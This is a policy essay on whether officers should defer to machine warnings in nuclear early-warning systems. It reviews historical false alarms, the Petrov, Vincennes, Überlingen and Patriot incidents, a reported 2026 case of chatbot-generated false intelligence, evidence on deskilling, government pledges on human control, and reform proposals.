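People in experiments know that nobody will die if they get the answer wrong, but operators of real warning systems have sometimes had to decide whether to believe a machine when lives depended on it. A few of these incidents are well documented. They differ in whether the machine was right and whether its operators could check it before they had to act, and both differences matter for a warning that cannot be checked.

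| Incident | Was the machine right? | Could operators check in time? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warning centres, 1979 | No | Yes, against satellite data | Raised the alert, then rejected the alarm |
| US warning centres, 1980 | No | Yes, against direct sensor feeds | Raised the alert, then rejected the alarm |
| Soviet warning bunker, 1983 | No | No | The duty officer declined to confirm an attack |
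| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, about altitude and radio code | Yes | Acted against the data and shot down an airliner |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | No | One aircraft's crew followed it, the other's did not |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | No | Barely | Fired on allied aircraft |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | No, according to CNN's sources | Yes | Prepared to board, then checked and stopped |

### Alarms that crews checked against the sensors

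On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's warning centre showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Operators had seen false warnings before, but Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this one had the unmistakable signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Commanders acted on the warning at once. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

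GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, attributed the alarm to test data that had entered the operational warning system by mistake. NORAD (1980) took about four months to establish the cause, and ran its final test on 14 February 1980. Crews had rejected the alarm within minutes without knowing why the computer had raised it. An officer facing an opaque AI system would be in much the same position, and could judge its warnings without understanding its reasoning as long as she had separate evidence about the missiles.

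Three more false alarms followed in the spring of 1980. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the defense secretary told President Carter that all three came from the same component. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and crews immediately recognised it as an anomaly. The next two caused more trouble. Accounts of them differ somewhat, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), but two US senators investigated within months and published a detailed account, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

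At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, the Pentagon's command post received its own indications of launches. Officers in the four command posts conferred and agreed that the data were wrong.

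Hart and Goldwater found that the crews had relied on three observations: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The sensor check was possible because satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also processed the data and sent the others its own result, so each post had two separate calculations to compare. Every false report on 3 June had come through the link from NORAD. A faulty circuit there had been inserting the digit 2 at random where a routine test message should have shown zero missiles.

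The faulty circuit was outside the computer that analysed the data. NORAD's analysis was correct, but the message reporting it was wrong. A superhuman system could have the same fault, and tests of its accuracy would not reveal it, because they score the system's conclusions rather than what appears on other people's screens. NORAD could not see the error either, because until June 1980 it had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

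In 1979 the simulated data formed a convincing picture of an attack, so only the sensor check would have been much use. An AI system that fuses all its sources would probably also present its errors as one coherent assessment. Officers would then not see the kind of oddities that showed the June alarms were false, unless the command posts kept separate access to the sensors. Dual phenomenology is the formal version of this safeguard.

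The bomber crews' response also shows that an officer can doubt an alarm and still act on it. Starting engines had little downside and would have saved aircraft in a real attack, so the controller did not need to be sure. Hart and Goldwater called the response prudent and said that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. But some precautions led to others. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference largely to end the incident, and this triggered standard preparations for an airborne command post in the Pacific. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

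A software change installed after the 3 June alarm was meant to catch any repetition. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false reports returned and the change did not identify them immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again. A new instruction required SAC's duty officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Previously, this check had depended on somebody thinking to make it.

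The senators were less comfortable about what happened after the crews recognised the error. They described "an air of confusion" and asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy could exploit this by planting an obviously false alarm shortly before a real attack. A more accurate machine might handle such a trick better than tired officers, if its developers had trained it on similar ones.

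Officials differed on how well people handled false alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the faulty information. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Dismissing many false alarms may make crews better at recognising them, quicker to assume that the next one is false, or both.

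### A doubt that nobody could confirm

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no equivalent of the American crews' second display, and any confirmation from radar would come only after he had to make his report.

Petrov declined to report the warning as a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, not five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket plumes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. In Petrov's own later accounts, however, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, which means he gave his superiors his own judgment rather than withholding the alarm from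 them.

Petrov's argument about the size of the attack can be illustrated with invented figures, using the earlier method for weighing evidence. Suppose one real first strike in 100 would begin with only five missiles, and half of all false alarms would look that small. The small number is then 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. If the alarm alone had raised the chance of an attack to 50 percent, the small number would have lowered it to about 2 percent. Petrov therefore had a reason for his doubt even though he could not test the satellites. He was exercising judgment, because the same reasoning would have pointed to a real attack if the screen had shown 500 missiles.

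Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles, and a better system would probably take that into account. Developers could easily give it a model of what a first strike should look like. An officer who then pointed out the number of missiles would add nothing, and might do harm by lowering the machine's estimate a second time for the same fact. Petrov's reasoning also relied on a guess about American strategy. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks would have had a reason to begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

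Nobody can know whether Petrov's decision prevented a mistaken nuclear retaliation, though Arab News claims it did. If he had reported an attack to his superiors, Soviet radars would have detected no missiles some minutes later, and the leaders might have waited. But Petrov thought his report would have been believed. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC thirty years later, and he said that nobody would have contradicted him.

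His remark about luck is a better guide to policy than his success, because another officer with the same screens might have followed the protocol and confirmed the attack. A procedure that depends on who is on duty can't be relied on at the next alarm, and this one would have failed if the missiles had been real.

### A correct reading that a crew rejected

On 3 July 1988, human error rather than machine error led the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The incident contrasts with the Petrov case, which people often cite to show that a human in the chain of command is a safeguard against machines.

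Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly different account, in which Aegis recorded the aircraft's data correctly but the crew had to identify the aircraft from that data. The recordings showed it climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and at least one associated it with the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter.

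The crew could have checked the spoken reports about the airliner in the roughly seven minutes between its take-off and the missile launch. A console on board displayed its altitude, and comparing successive readings would have shown that it was climbing. A nearby American frigate was tracking the same aircraft, and the frigate's captain did not consider it a threat. The officer who fired acted on spoken reports that contradicted both sources.

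The investigators suggested that stress and fixation on the expected threat unconsciously distorted how the crew read the data. The crew had some reason to fear an attack, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the previous year and killed 37 sailors. The aircraft they were tracking also failed to answer the ship's radio warnings. A high estimate of danger was reasonable, but it should have changed only how much evidence the crew needed, and it seems to have changed what they believed they saw on their screens.

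This case gives the strongest support for deferring to the machine. If the captain had fired only when the recorded altitude and code agreed with the crew's reports, he would probably have spared the airliner. The case also weakens the idea that people are naturally more cautious than machines. An officer's override can turn a correct "no attack" into a false alarm, and requiring human approval for a launch protects against that only if the machine's contrary reading reaches the person who decides.

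### When pilots must obey the machine

Aviation has gone further than any other field in settling beforehand whether operators should follow a machine's warning. Most airliners carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to work out whether their paths will cross. If a collision is close, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

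On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two stations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. The cargo plane's pilots followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but obeyed the controller. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

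The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the TCAS instruction and the collision. At night, they could not work out whether TCAS or the controller had better information, and the controller gave them the wrong direction for the other aircraft. TCAS had direct and frequent measurements, while the controller relied on slower radar and did not know what either aircraft's TCAS had instructed. German investigators found the rules for such conflicts incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

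The rule that pilots must follow TCAS instructions is a precedent for requiring a person to defer to a machine that she cannot check in time. The pilot need not understand the calculation or form an opinion about it. She may depart from the instruction only because of dangers that she can see and the system cannot detect, such as terrain or a failing engine. Controllers must stop giving manoeuvre instructions to a crew that has reported a TCAS instruction.

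Part of aviation's approach would suit a warning centre. The conflict at Überlingen was partly between two authorities, and a rule written in advance now spares pilots from having to choose between them in half a minute. Officers could similarly agree in peacetime that a machine's alarm will always send the president to shelter, whatever the officer on duty thinks. A mistake would do little harm, as when a pilot climbs a few hundred feet unnecessarily.

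A mistaken launch of nuclear weapons would be far worse than a mistake in following TCAS. Engineers can also test TCAS in realistic encounters, but they cannot test a warning system on a real nuclear attack. TCAS works partly because both aircraft obey it and make coordinated manoeuvres, whereas rival states have no such arrangement. If one side's system raises an alarm and its bombers take off, the other side's system may treat that as evidence of an attack, so obedience on both sides could make the crisis worse.

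### When following the machine killed allies

Within a year of Überlingen, operators of another system caused deaths for the opposite reason, by acting on a machine's wrong classification. Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to detect, classify and shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile coming straight at it. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

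The British accident investigation into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Without its normal data link to headquarters, the crew could not compare its track with the wider air picture. The software's criteria for an anti-radar missile were so broad that a descending jet could meet them, and the Tornado's identification signal did not work. The investigators concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

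The crew could have discovered the error by waiting, without a second sensor or an understanding of the software, because the same machine would soon have corrected itself. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so they had a strong reason not to wait. A state whose land-based missiles are vulnerable faces a similar temptation not to wait when a warning system reports an attack.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The panel also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, and many batteries watching each flight, even a tiny misclassification rate would eventually produce a fatal error.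 For the same reason, a nuclear alarm on an ordinary day is likely to be false even if the warning system is very accurate.

The panel wanted Patriot operators to have more involvement and control, whereas after Überlingen the aviation authorities wanted pilots to have less discretion. The two reforms are consistent because the systems carry different risks. TCAS calls for a small manoeuvre, and only when two aircraft are already close, but a Patriot engagement kills whoever is aboard the target, and most of the aircraft in the sky were friendly. A nuclear warning resembles TCAS in leaving operators little time, but it is closer to Patriot in its risks, with real attacks much rarer and a false alarm much more harmful.

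Even here there was a case for deferring to the system. The panel judged Patriot's engagements of the nine ballistic missiles successful, and a crew that questioned every classification might have let some through. A commander who knew only that three airmen had died would have a poor basis for choosing how automatic the system should be.

### The Chinese ship

The only recent case involves a generative AI system and an intelligence claim, which officials had time to check. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said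 that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of AI. According to the CNN story, as reposted by the website nuclear-news, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and distributed it. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

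One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". This account rests on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN. Three Democratic senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. It is also uncertain whether boarding a Chinese ship would have led to fighting.

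If the account is accurate, officers could check the machine's assessment by testing the claim about the cargo against the underlying intelligence, and somebody eventually did so. But the check almost did not happen. The machine's conclusion looked like an ordinary report by a human analyst, so the people who planned the operation had no particular reason to question how it had been made. Unlike participants in the aircraft experiments, who knew whether their adviser was an algorithm, those who acted on this advice apparently did not know at first that it came from a machine.

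Hidden use of AI could also lead officers to overestimate how much a second report confirms an alarm. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, an AI alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises it to about 9 percent. A second, independent report of equal strength would raise it to about 91 percent, but a report from an analyst who had asked the same AI system would leave it at 9 percent. An officer who saw both reports in their usual formats could not tell whether the second was independent.

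Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That reasonably describes the analyst's behavior, though CNN didn't report whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer against the original reporting. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution and once served as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A careless analyst might therefore have made much of the same mistake without a chatbot, only more slowly.

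CNN's sources suggested why this may happen more often. Some said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically. Officials also said that different parts of government used different tools and had no single standard for verifying the results. As in the reported targeting in Gaza, this time pressure comes from commanders rather than from missile flight times. Even a service with days to check a strategic warning can lose that time if nobody asks for a check.

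### A small and unrepresentative set

These incidents are known because something went badly wrong or nearly did. Historians rarely write about a pilot who follows a collision-avoidance (TCAS) instruction and lands safely, or a warning officer who correctly accepts that a missile launch is a test. The famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often operators defer to machines, or how often they are right to.

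Hart and Goldwater counted 147 American conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Only four events reached a threat assessment conference, and two of them are famous. In one of the others, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch; in the other, one of four Soviet submarine missiles launched in a training exercise had an unusual projected impact area. Nobody has published a comparable account of how officers weighed the machine's output in the remaining cases. Until June 1980, NORAD kept no record of equipment faults that sent out false information; its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year.

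Secrecy reduces the sample further. The public learned of the 28 May alarm much later than the two in June, and most of what is known about 1983 comes from Petrov's memory. No nuclear state has an incentive to publish a case in which its officers wrongly confirmed an attack and someone more senior overruled them.

Because every nuclear alarm so far has been false, these cases cannot show whether officers would also doubt a warning of a real attack. The cases are also subject to a selection effect, because if officers had doubted a real alarm, or if a false one had led to war, people would probably not be discussing it as an instructive incident.

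None of these machines was superhuman at warning. The systems of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had faults that a person could spot with a phone call or common sense. Aegis and TCAS are the nearest equivalents to a superhuman system because they measured altitude and closing speed better than people could. In both cases, the people who acted against the machine made the situation worse. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the court studies on overrides, which cover many thousands of decisions.

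### Whether officers will still be able to check

The crews on duty during the 1979 and 1980 false alarms recognised them as false partly because they worked with raw sensor displays every day. If a machine takes over most of the sorting of sensor data, officers may lose that skill even if they are still allowed to check the machine's assessments.

The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for highlighting suspicious areas. It covered only examinations that doctors performed without the tool. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 such examinations. In the three months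 afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points means that doctors may have missed about one in five patients with a detectable growth when the tool was off. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to its prompts become less attentive without them. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The centres also performed far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in all, so haste or fatigue may explain part of the fall. Even the examinations that used AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below the rate before the tool arrived. Such tools usually raise detection, so something other than lost skill probably contributed too.

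Intelligence work may face a similar risk. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies they need for rare exceptions. It also reports research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and relied on results they knew were wrong. Neither shows that analysts are less skilled when they return to working alone, which the colonoscopy study tried to measure.

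A loss of skill could make an officer's dissent too weak to stop a launch. In the earlier example with even prior odds of an attack, dissent from an officer who was right 99 percent of the time was enough to prevent the launch. If her accuracy had slipped to 90 percent, the same dissent would leave the probability of an attack at 99.1 percent, just above the launch threshold, although she might feel as sure of her judgment as before.

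Officers would retain some checking skills more easily than others. Regular drills can preserve the habit of telephoning a radar site or comparing two feeds, provided the lines work. Judging whether a faint smudge is a missile is closer to what the colonoscopists do, and officers need many real examples to stay good at it. Northrop Grumman's filter removed 80 percent of false tracks in its trial. That would spare crews much tedious work, but it would also remove most of the cases on which they learn to tell false tracks from real ones.

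Lost skill would also distort the comparison that deference depends on. If a government tests its officers against the machine after they have used it for five years and the machine does much better, part of that margin may come from the officers' decline. To find out how much, the government would have to measure how well its officers worked unaided before it installed the system, and keep a group of them working that way.

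## What governments have promised and what has been proposed

Governments with nuclear weapons have made several promises about AI, nearly all about human control. Most seem intended to prevent a machine from launching missiles by itself. Whether a promise also applies when an officer passes on an alarm she cannot check depends on which steps it puts under human control and what those humans must be able to do at each step.

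### What the promises would allow

In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense made the broadest American commitment, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Informing that decision must include telling the president that an attack is under way, so the promise covers warning centres, which most other commitments do not.

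The wording requires a person at each critical step but does not require that she be able to test what reaches her, so an officer who simply forwarded the machine's result could satisfy it. It can also be read more strictly, since there would be little reason to require a person only to forward messages. The rest of the passage favours the stricter reading. The department bases its confidence on redundant sensors that detect and characterise attacks, and on a deliberative process that gives the president time to gather information. If an AI characterised the attacks and nobody could test its assessment, there would still be a human in the loop, but the department's reasons for confidence would no longer hold.

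The promise also covers only decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. If a machine predicted an attack for the following week and commanders responded by putting bombers on alert, the promise would arguably not apply.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. The three governments said they would maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They did not define "control", but it requires more than presence, and an officer who has no grounds for rejecting a warning hardly controls it. Britain had also promised that summer to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. That promise is easier to keep,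 because a prime minister who believed an alarm that no one could check would still have political control. The promise also matters less, because Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and has little reason to fire before incoming warheads land.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a notable step for China, but the statement covers only the final decision. A president could order a launch based on a warning that nobody had checked and still be consistent with it.

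Congress adopted a narrower rule the following month, in the annual defence authorization act. It declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Under that principle, someone must act before a weapon is fired, so a lack of response can't authorize a launch. The same provision protects the validation of orders from command authorities but does not mention validating the warnings sent to them.

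A promise that humans will make the final decision rules out little, as a Soviet system from the Cold War shows. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the system, known as "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. The official would have had little besides the machine's report to go on, but he would have made the final decision himself, so the system would arguably meet the standard that Biden and Xi affirmed.

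The UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025. In the text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This demand covers the systems as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it seems to include warning, though that depends on what a government counts as part of such a system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications includes situational awareness, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems.

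"Oversight" is also ambiguous. An officer who cannot check an alarm does not oversee it, but her government may still oversee the system if it tests the software, limits its use and can switch it off. The resolution's supporters could insist on oversight by the officer, while its critics could offer oversight by the government.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea opposed it, which means that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Such resolutions are not legally binding, and Mexico's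 delegate, who introduced the text, said it proposed no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

Three of the governments that voted against the UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control had promised in 2022 that humans would make the decisions, so the votes do not show that those governments want machines to decide. The American objection to a companion resolution on military AI may better explain the opposition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious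 step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

The NPT's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it left no agreed text on AI. On 19 October 2026 India told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Biden–Xi statement, this covers the final decision but not the warning assessments that inform it. India also reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That policy reduces the danger of a false alarm only if India's leaders wait for proof of an attack, because a leader who believed a false alarm and fired at once would strike first while thinking he was retaliating.

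Defenders of these promises can fairly reply that leaders have never checked warnings themselves. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's remark that the existing system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors" and communications. But so far the president has relied on officers who could compare one sensor with another. Without their check, the president would be endorsing a warning that nobody had tested, and no promise on record would clearly have been broken. Su and her colleagues find that states broadly agree on human control but have not yet defined which actions must stay under it.

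### Why leaders may defer anyway

There is a serious case for using AI in warning. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the optimists' view that AI could process far more data than people can under time pressure, and so reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Keeping existing equipment is also risky, since equipment without modern AI produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Su and her colleagues add that faster detection could give leaders more time.

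Warning systems that miss fewer attacks could also make leaders more patient. Su and her colleagues describe fears of missing a stealthy or very fast strike, which can push a government to adopt more automation or to launch on warning. A leader who trusted his sensors to catch such a strike would have less reason to act on an ambiguous signal. This is perhaps the best argument for better warning. It applies to rivals too, since the United States is safer if Russian and Chinese leaders are confident they would see a real attack.

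Governments could get most of these benefits without giving up any checks. An AI could search for faint launches while officers kept access to the raw feeds and telephone contact with radar crews. Several pressures work against keeping these checks.

Weapons are getting faster or harder to detect, which leaves less time to check a warning. Schwartz and Horowitz list hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones among the technologies that advocates of automation cite. A checking procedure that takes six minutes is useless if leaders have only five. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams writes that AI may itself shorten decision times until people have to rely on it to keep up. She doubts that anyone knows what meaningful human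 control would mean in that case.

*AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, warns that the hope of a strategic edge and the fear of falling behind could start a race to install AI before anyone has verified its reliability. The risk is especially high for warning systems because rivals cannot see how well each other's systems work. If one government believed that its rival could detect and assess an attack in two minutes, it might drop a four-minute step from its own process, even if the rival's system was mediocre.

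Officials are also openly interested in machine analysis. The Defense Innovation Unit has sought patterns beyond human analysis, and the STRATCOM commander has described AI as central. Williams notes that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support in conventional wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran. An officer trained on such tools would arrive at the warning centre in the habit of relying on them.

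Governments relied on computers for strategic warning before today's AI. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. Schwartz and Horowitz say the resulting bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN was not superhuman, and a better program might have detected the slant in its inputs. But its users had days or weeks to question its results, and the bias came from the people who chose its data.

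### The bargaining value of an automatic threat

Leaders may also want other governments to know that persuasion won't change a machine's conclusion. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear launch has a similar effect.

In a 2023 survey experiment, 800 British adults imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some read that President Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others read that an AI would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. People in the automatic group put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher,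 and 20 percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the others.

The effect weakened in harder tests. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, the researchers removed the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automatic threat more credible, but they were no longer significantly less willing to defy it. In a third survey, 117 members of the British parliament put the probability of nuclear use at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without, a difference that chance could easily explain, but their support for defying the threat was about nine percentage points lower when it was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters.

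The surveys tested automatic launch, not warning, and the respondents knew that no missile was really aimed at them. But the imaginary machine acted on an early-warning report, so a false warning could have triggered a launch. It seems likely that a leader could gain some of the same credibility by announcing that he would act on his warning system without waiting for anyone to check it. Deference would then be a bargaining tool, and he would lose leverage by restoring the check. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they found that the public, though not the members of parliament, thought it made an accidental nuclear strike more likely.

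### Proposals that would restore a check

Reformers have proposed ways to keep an assessment that officers cannot check from starting a war. Some proposals would restore a check, some would allow more time for one, and others would reduce the harm an unchecked mistake could do.

| Proposal | Restores a check? | Buys time? | Lowers the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that argues an alarm is false | Sometimes | No, it uses some | No |
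| Separately built warning systems | Partly | No | No |
| Fail-safe reviews | Only before a crisis | No | No |
| Keeping manual skills | Yes, for some alarms | No | No |
| Barring uncheckable outputs from launch decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Crisis hotlines | Sometimes | Sometimes | Slightly |
| Postures that do not require launch before impact | Yes, eventually | Yes | Yes |

Sankaran proposes an AI that would counter fears of an impending attack by arguing that no launch was happening. Its developers would train it on past false alarms, and it would consider each new alert not only from a technical perspective. He hopes it would help leaders resist pressure, as Petrov did in 1983.

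A program that always argues that an alarm is false can explain away a real one. Its arguments are useful only if they are noticeably weaker when the attack is real, which developers can measure on ordinary missile launches. Suppose it made a strong case against 90 percent of false alarms and 20 percent of real ones. If the estimated chance of attack was 50 percent, a strong case would lower it to 18 percent and a weak one would raise it to 89 percent. If the program made a strong case against 90 percent of both real and false alarms, its arguments would not change the estimate.

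Sankaran also wants the program to reassure leaders that a response is justified when it cannot explain the alarm away, which is the riskier half of his proposal. In the example, when the program finds no fault, there is still an 11 percent chance that the alarm is false, far too high for a launch under the earlier assumptions. A shaken president might well take the program's failure to find a fault as proof that there was none. The program would do more good by naming something officers could check, such as whether another satellite that should have detected the launch did so. A debate between two AI systems would also help most in this way.

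A government could also have separate teams build two warning systems that never see each other's output. If each raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet cases, and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in one quiet case in a million. If the prior chance of attack was 1 in 1,000 and both systems warned of one, the chance that the attack was real would be 99.9 percent.

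Independent systems are hard to build because the two teams might train on the same simulated attacks, use the same satellites, and hire engineers from the same companies. If only a tenth of one system's false alarms also occurred in the other, the chance of a real attack after they agreed would fall to about 91 percent, below the 99 percent launch threshold. Even two copies of VRYAN from different laboratories would have agreed if the same officials had chosen their data.

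Evaluators can measure part of this overlap by comparing the systems' mistakes on real launches. Developers can reduce it by giving each system a different type of sensor, the safeguard Richter and Tom looked for in Chinese writing. Neither step shows how the two systems would behave in a nuclear attack designed to fool both. But officers could at least see when satellite and radar data had separately led to the same result, which a single fused verdict would hide.

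A fail-safe review independently examines whether nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 posture review, the Pentagon said it would commission one, as Congress had directed, covering nuclear weapons, command systems and the systems that detect and assess attacks. Ernest Moniz, then head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed it as a way to strengthen safeguards against false warnings and blunders. Williams now calls for new reviews focused on AI in every nuclear-armed state. She argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central, or that tests can adequately validate the technology.

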